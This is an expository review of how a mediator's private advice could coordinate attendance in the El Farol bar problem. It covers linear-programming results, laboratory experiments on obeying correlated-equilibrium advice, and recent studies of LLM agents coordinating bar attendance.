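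*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows how a mediator can lead players to an equilibrium of its choice by giving advice and paying them to follow it. The average payment can shrink towards zero as the players learn, but someone has to fund the payments at the start. A dance hall would probably have to pay its first guests, since advice alone cannot break people's habit of staying home.

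### When only the mediator knows how good the evening will be

In the model, everyone knows what the bar is like and only the crowd is uncertain. A real mediator may also know whether the band has cancelled. This knowledge can replace the evenings when the mediator deliberately keeps the bar empty, and it makes advice useful even at bars where c is below 1.

Ordinary advice gains nothing in the pub with c = 0.5, s1 = 2 and s2 = 2. Suppose that on one evening in five the band fails to appear and going costs 3, whatever the crowd. If nobody knows in advance, half the town goes every evening, and going costs 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average, the same as staying home. If everybody knows, they all stay home on the bad evenings and three quarters of them go on the good ones, when crowding raises the cost to 1. Either way, the town gains nothing from the pub.

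A mediator who alone knows about the band can tell everyone to stay home on the bad evenings and send the optimal 37.5 per cent on the good ones. Someone who hears "stay" thinks there is a 29 per cent chance that the band has cancelled. Going would cost her 1.04 on average, so she obeys. The town's average cost is 0.775, the same as under a planner, who would also keep everyone home on the bad evenings. The mediator doesn't have to waste any good evenings, provided that the band fails at least 19 per cent of the time. If the band were more reliable, people would ignore this advice.

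The town therefore does better when only the mediator knows about the band. Telling the players as well would remove the whole gain.

Players may also know things that the mediator does not, such as how tired they are. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator collects private reports before giving advice, and the rule must make it worthwhile for players both to report honestly and to follow the advice. Accepting advice in advance then becomes ambiguous. *The power of mediators* distinguishes a player who can only refuse the advice altogether from one who can refuse it for one kind of private information, for example only on evenings when she is tired.

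### More than two options

Mitsche and colleagues left open the case of a town with two bars, where each person has three choices. They asked how many different crowd patterns the best advice would need in that case. They also noted that Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden's fast general method for finding correlated equilibria does not extend to large-population games.

The fact about linear programming that Rudov and colleagues use limits how many crowd patterns the mediator needs. With k options there are k(k − 1) obedience conditions, one for each piece of advice and each way of disobeying it, so some best rule needs at most k(k − 1) + 1 crowd patterns. For one bar and home the limit is 3, though the exact solution needs only 2. For two bars and home it is 7, and the true number may again be smaller.

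Finding the patterns is harder than counting them. With one bar, every improvement in the proof made the crowd larger or smaller, and it was always clear which people the mediator had to deter. With two bars, someone told to stay home could be tempted by either, and someone sent to one might prefer the other. Emptying one bar deters uninvited guests there, but if the mediator sends the displaced people to the other bar, that also changes how tempting that bar is.

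## Do people and AI agents follow such advice?

The theory assumes that people follow advice whenever they would gain nothing by ignoring it. To test this, experimenters first need to know how people play such games without advice.

### People without a mediator

Economists usually study the question as a *market entry game*, in which each player enters a market or stays out, and the payoff from entering falls as more players enter. It is like a bar that a guest enjoys most when alone, and less with each additional guest.

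Amnon Rapoport and co-authors ran many of these experiments from the 1990s onwards. According to the summary in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004), the average number of entrants came close to equilibrium, but individual behaviour did not fit any Nash equilibrium. Some people made the same choice every time and others kept switching. In one of the experiments, 12 people played 20 rounds, and average entry approached equilibrium faster when players had more information.

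Twenty rounds may be too few for habits to form, so Duffy and Hopkins had nine groups of six people play the same game 100 times. Staying out paid $8. A lone entrant got $10.20, and each further entrant lowered every entrant's payoff by $2, so two entrants got $8.20 each and three got $6.20 each. In the pure equilibria, exactly two people enter. In the equilibrium where all six randomise alike, each enters with probability 0.22, and the number of entrants averages 1.32 with a standard deviation of about 1.

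| What players saw after each round | Average number of entrants | Standard deviation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 1.65 to 2.10 | 0.84 to 1.09 | $7.76 to $7.85 |
| Also how many had entered | 2.13 to 2.39 | 0.90 to 0.99 | $7.47 to $7.68 |
| Also who had entered | 2.18 to 2.21 | 0.52 to 0.83 | $7.70 to $7.83 |

Each range covers three groups. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the average number of entrants is between 1.1 and 2.1, so the groups were in or near that range. Yet all nine earned less than $8 a round, so they would have done better if nobody had ever entered. Fluctuations in the number of entrants caused most of the loss. Compared with everyone staying out, a round with four entrants costs the group $15.20, while a round with one entrant gains it only $2.20.

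Duffy and Hopkins also prove that two common models of learning lead players in this game to sort themselves into regular entrants and people who stay out, much as Whitehead's urn learners do. Two of the three groups that could see who had entered sorted themselves this way, with the same two people entering in each of the last 46 rounds in one group and the last 15 in the other. The third group did so for only seven rounds. Groups with less information moved toward the same pattern more slowly.

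The learning models don't explain why seeing individual choices should help, but reputation may be part of the reason. In the group that settled first, three people competed for the two places and earned only $6.20 a round for ten rounds, until one of them gave up. But Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of this.

Sorting brings the average payoff to only $8.07. The group would earn most, $8.37 each, if one person entered per round, but no group took turns in this way. A mediator could have raised the average to $8.33 by sending in one randomly chosen player in seven rounds out of eight and two in the other. Players would do best to obey, because over eight such rounds they would be told to stay out 39 times in total, and entering anyway would gain 20 cents on 35 of those occasions and lose $1.80 on the other four, a small loss overall.

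The evidence from minority games is less settled. Chmura and Pitz (2006), in *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, had people choose 100 times between two roads, and those on the less crowded road won each time. Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011), in *The Minority Game Unpacked*, conclude from earlier experiments of this kind that people who play together repeatedly coordinate remarkably efficiently, although they do not play a Nash equilibrium. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, describe later work by Chmura and Pitz as showing large swings and frequent extremes. The two accounts agree that play rarely matches an equilibrium, but differ on how wasteful it is.

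### Private advice in the laboratory

The best evidence on obedience comes from two-player games like the one in which each player insists or yields. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, used these payoffs:

| | Other player yields | Other player insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 7 | 3 |
| Insist | 9 | 0 |

The experiment had 192 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played 40 rounds against changing opponents. In 20 of the rounds, a computer drew a plan from a published lottery and privately showed each player her own part of it. The instructions said that following the advice was optional. Each participant saw one of four lotteries:

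- **Good advice.** Both yield, only the first player insists, or only the second does, with equal probability. This is a correlated equilibrium and beats any fair lottery over Nash equilibria.
- **Nash advice.** One player insists and the other yields, with equal odds for the two roles.
- **Bad advice.** One player insists and the other yields in 80 per cent of rounds, and both insist in the rest. Players still do best to obey if the others obey, but they earn less than they would without advice.
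- **Tempting advice.** Both yield in 80 per cent of rounds, and only one insists in the rest. Payoffs would be highest if everyone obeyed, but a player told to yield would gain by insisting.

| Advice | Payoff if all obey | Actual payoff | Advice followed | Expected if players ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 5.44 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| Nash | 6.00 | 5.65 | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Bad | 4.80 | 5.18 | 54.1% | 48.3% |
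| Tempting | 6.80 | 5.35 | 59.9% | 58.0% |
| None | | 5.39 | | |

The last column assumes that players randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, which would match the advice about half the time. Compared with that benchmark, good advice and Nash advice clearly changed behaviour. The tempting advice made almost no difference, and in the last five rounds players followed it only 50.8 per cent of the time. So players seem to have noticed when advice was worth disobeying, and they did not obey merely to please the experimenter.

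The bad advice passes the same theoretical test as the good advice, yet people followed it little more often than chance would predict. That test, the obedience condition, guarantees only that a player does best to obey if she trusts the others to obey. *Coordination via correlation* points out that a signal players can share adds equilibria to a game, which makes coordination harder. Ignoring the signal is always one of the equilibria, and with the bad advice it was also the more profitable one.

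Even the good advice hardly raised payoffs. The expected gain over play without advice was 0.95 points a round, but the actual gain was 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. Both players obeyed in only 53 per cent of rounds, and one player's obedience may be wasted when the other disobeys. Under the plan, the two players never both insist, but they did so in 14 per cent of rounds, compared with 16 per cent without advice.

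Nash advice gave one player 9 and the other 3 in every round, so it also tested whether people accept the worse role. Players followed the advice to yield 78 per cent of the time and the advice to insist 57 per cent of the time. People in this game yield about 60 per cent of the time anyway, so the higher figure for yielding does not show that they preferred the worse role. The advice raised the frequency of each choice by about 17 percentage points. The roles evened out over many rounds, so Duffy and Feltovich did not test advice that always favours the same person, such as a list of permanent regulars at a bar.

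### Why people disobey

Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007) tested advice in a game with the same structure. Players earned 39 each if both yielded and 3 each if both insisted. If only one insisted, that player earned 48 and the other earned 9. The advice was for both to yield in a quarter of rounds and for one player to insist in the others. If everyone followed it, players would average 31.1, compared with 28.5 if they tossed a coin to decide who insisted. According to Duffy and Feltovich, players followed the advice about 80 per cent of the time in the main version of the experiment.

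Cason and Sharma conclude that people disobey the advice because they doubt that others will obey. Participants followed the advice more often when they played against robots that always obeyed. They might have done so because they did not mind a robot earning more or less than they did, so Cason and Sharma also ran a version in which another person received the robot's earnings. Participants still followed the advice.

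The later experiment fits this explanation. Duffy and Feltovich found that participants were more likely to follow advice if doing so had benefited them before, although this explained only a small part of their behaviour. With good advice and Nash advice, people who obeyed more often also earned more, but this link disappeared with bad advice because so many opponents disobeyed that obeying brought little gain.

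### What the same obedience would do at the two bars

People told to yield under the good advice disobeyed 27 per cent of the time. That far exceeds the margins worked out earlier for dance hall A and pub B. The rate comes from pairs of students and may not hold for a town, but it gives a rough idea of how much disobedience a mediator might face.

Suppose that 27 per cent of the people told to stay away from the dance hall go anyway, while everyone told to go obeys. On an "empty" evening 243 people turn up, each at a cost of about 1.39. That is still worse than staying home, so the possibility of an empty evening still deters people from disobeying, though less strongly. If the mediator calls an empty evening one time in six instead of one in ten, the others told to stay away still do best to obey. The average cost per player is then about 0.48, more than twice the 0.20 with full obedience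 but less than half the cost without advice.

The advice fails at pub B. The same 243 people are close to the ideal crowd of 225, so they have an almost perfect evening on the nights when the pub is meant to be empty. On every evening, then, going uninvited is better than staying home, whatever the value of p.

None of the studies reviewed here tested advice that sometimes empties a venue, and none tested private recommendations in a larger entry or route-choice game. The closest case is Duffy and Feltovich's bad advice, which tells both players to insist, the worst joint outcome, in one round out of five. The bar mediator's rule also includes deliberately bad evenings, but like the good advice it leaves everyone better off on average, so the experiments do not show how people would react to it. They might accept the empty evenings for the sake of the good ones, or stop trusting the mediator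 after the first few empty evenings.

Players in the laboratory also had a stronger incentive to obey. Under the good advice, a player told to yield expected to lose half a point by insisting, if her opponent obeyed. Under the best rule at either bar, a person told to stay home has nothing to lose by going. Even the 73 per cent obedience seen in the laboratory may therefore be optimistic for a mediator who uses no safety margin.

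### AI agents that talk

Three recent studies put agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into versions of the bar problem. The agents talk openly or act on a shared record of attendance, with no mediator or private signals. The studies are therefore evidence about the problem a mediator would have to solve.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. Each agent could exchange messages with others nearby. The prompt did not give the agents a goal, a payoff or the bar's capacity. Agents inside the bar learned only whether it was comfortable. The bar counted as comfortable when fewer than 12 agents were inside.

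Most agents headed for the bar anyway. In all ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold and then settled slightly above it. Agents inside the bar did respond to crowding. They stayed where they were in 76.5 per cent of their moves when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4 per cent when it was crowded.

Agents outside the bar also stayed put more often when it was crowded (81.2 per cent of the time) than when it was not (39.0 per cent). Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for the crowd to thin, but agents outside received no report on the crowd and could not exchange messages with those inside. The difference could instead come from timing, because crowding came later in the runs, when the agents still outside may have been mostly those that had settled there.

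When Takata and colleagues replaced the word "bar" with "library" in the prompt, agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. The model's associations with bars therefore shaped the outcome, along with the crowding rule. In one extra run, some groups talked it over and left together to make room for others. This resembles what a mediator tries to arrange, but these agents had no stated payoff to lose by leaving, so the run is little evidence of whether agents with something to lose would follow a mediator's advice.

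### AI agents that share a history

Mori and Johnson removed the conversation and stated the payoffs. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to go or stay away, with room for only one or two. An agent scored +1 for going when there was room or staying away when too many went, and −1 otherwise. Each agent received the capacity and recent attendance. Most also had a short personality description, such as cautious or optimistic.

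With four agents and two places, the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. The smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had tossed a fair coin, they would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent.

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can coordinate worse, but they acknowledge that they did not fully control the comparison. Personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs, and they report no confidence intervals. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

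The coin toss is also a demanding benchmark for agents told to maximise their own score. Under these payoffs, four players who all go with the same probability are in equilibrium when that probability is 0.65, and they then overload the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to that. In other equilibria, exactly three agents go every time and every round is an overload. If one of the three stayed home, the overload would end, but that agent would still score −1 and so has no reason to switch. Much of the overload could therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from faulty reasoning.

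Personality made a larger difference than model size. With three agents and one place, independent agents that each go a third of the time would cause an overload in 25.9 per cent of rounds, and the symmetric equilibrium would cause one in 50 per cent. Groups of larger models produced these figures:

| Description given to all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
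| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike tend to make the same choices, which makes demand vary more. If every pair of N agents has correlation ρ, the variance of attendance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent choices. The argument is sound, but their measurements show little of this correlation. On a scale where 3 means that three agents' choices are uncorrelated, these groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98. Going too often is enough to explain the optimists' result, since three independent agents that each go 80 per cent of the time would cause an overload in about 90 per cent of rounds.

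The headline overload rate for larger models, 72.5 per cent, also needs checking. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so at that rate the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a behavioural group of 42 that took part in overloads in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. The group's average would be higher than that even if the other 23 agents never took part in an overload, so the two figures could not both describe the same runs.

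### When agents see more of one another

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, play 20 rounds. Going paid 10 if at most six agents went and −2 otherwise, while staying home paid 1. All agents learned the previous attendance. Ilami and Heydari then let some agents see what particular others had chosen in past rounds, and expanded this access until every agent could see every other agent's choices.

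Total welfare, with later rounds counting slightly less, fell by about 35 per cent, from 192 when agents saw no individual choices to 125 when they saw all of them. Both figures are averages over 12 runs. The decline was not steady, since welfare was still 196 with 25 of the 90 possible links between agents.

Welfare would be about 128 if all ten agents stayed home every round and about 821 if exactly six went every round. The agents achieved about 9 per cent of this possible gain over staying home when they could not see one another's choices, and none of it with full visibility.

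Welfare also varied with who could see whom. With 40 links, it was 163 when a few well-connected agents formed a hub, and 110 when the agents formed two tight clusters with a narrow bridge between them. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster gets stuck in its own bad pattern. They add that several features of these networks changed together, so they cannot identify the cause from this experiment.

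The finding may not carry over to other models or wordings. Ilami and Heydari used a single model, and they chose the capacity and the prompt after pilot runs so that attendance would swing instead of collapsing to zero. The prompt told agents that going was usually the better choice.

More visibility is also very different from private advice. A record of past choices gives agents more to react to, and if they react in similar ways they can all be wrong together. A mediator's draw tells some agents to go and others to stay home. As at the step bar with room for 60, a mediator here could draw six names each round and publish the list, and nobody would gain by going against it. If all ten agents followed it, welfare would be 821. Ilami and Heydari's agents never received such a list, so it is untested in this game whether a language model would act as if the other nine will follow it.
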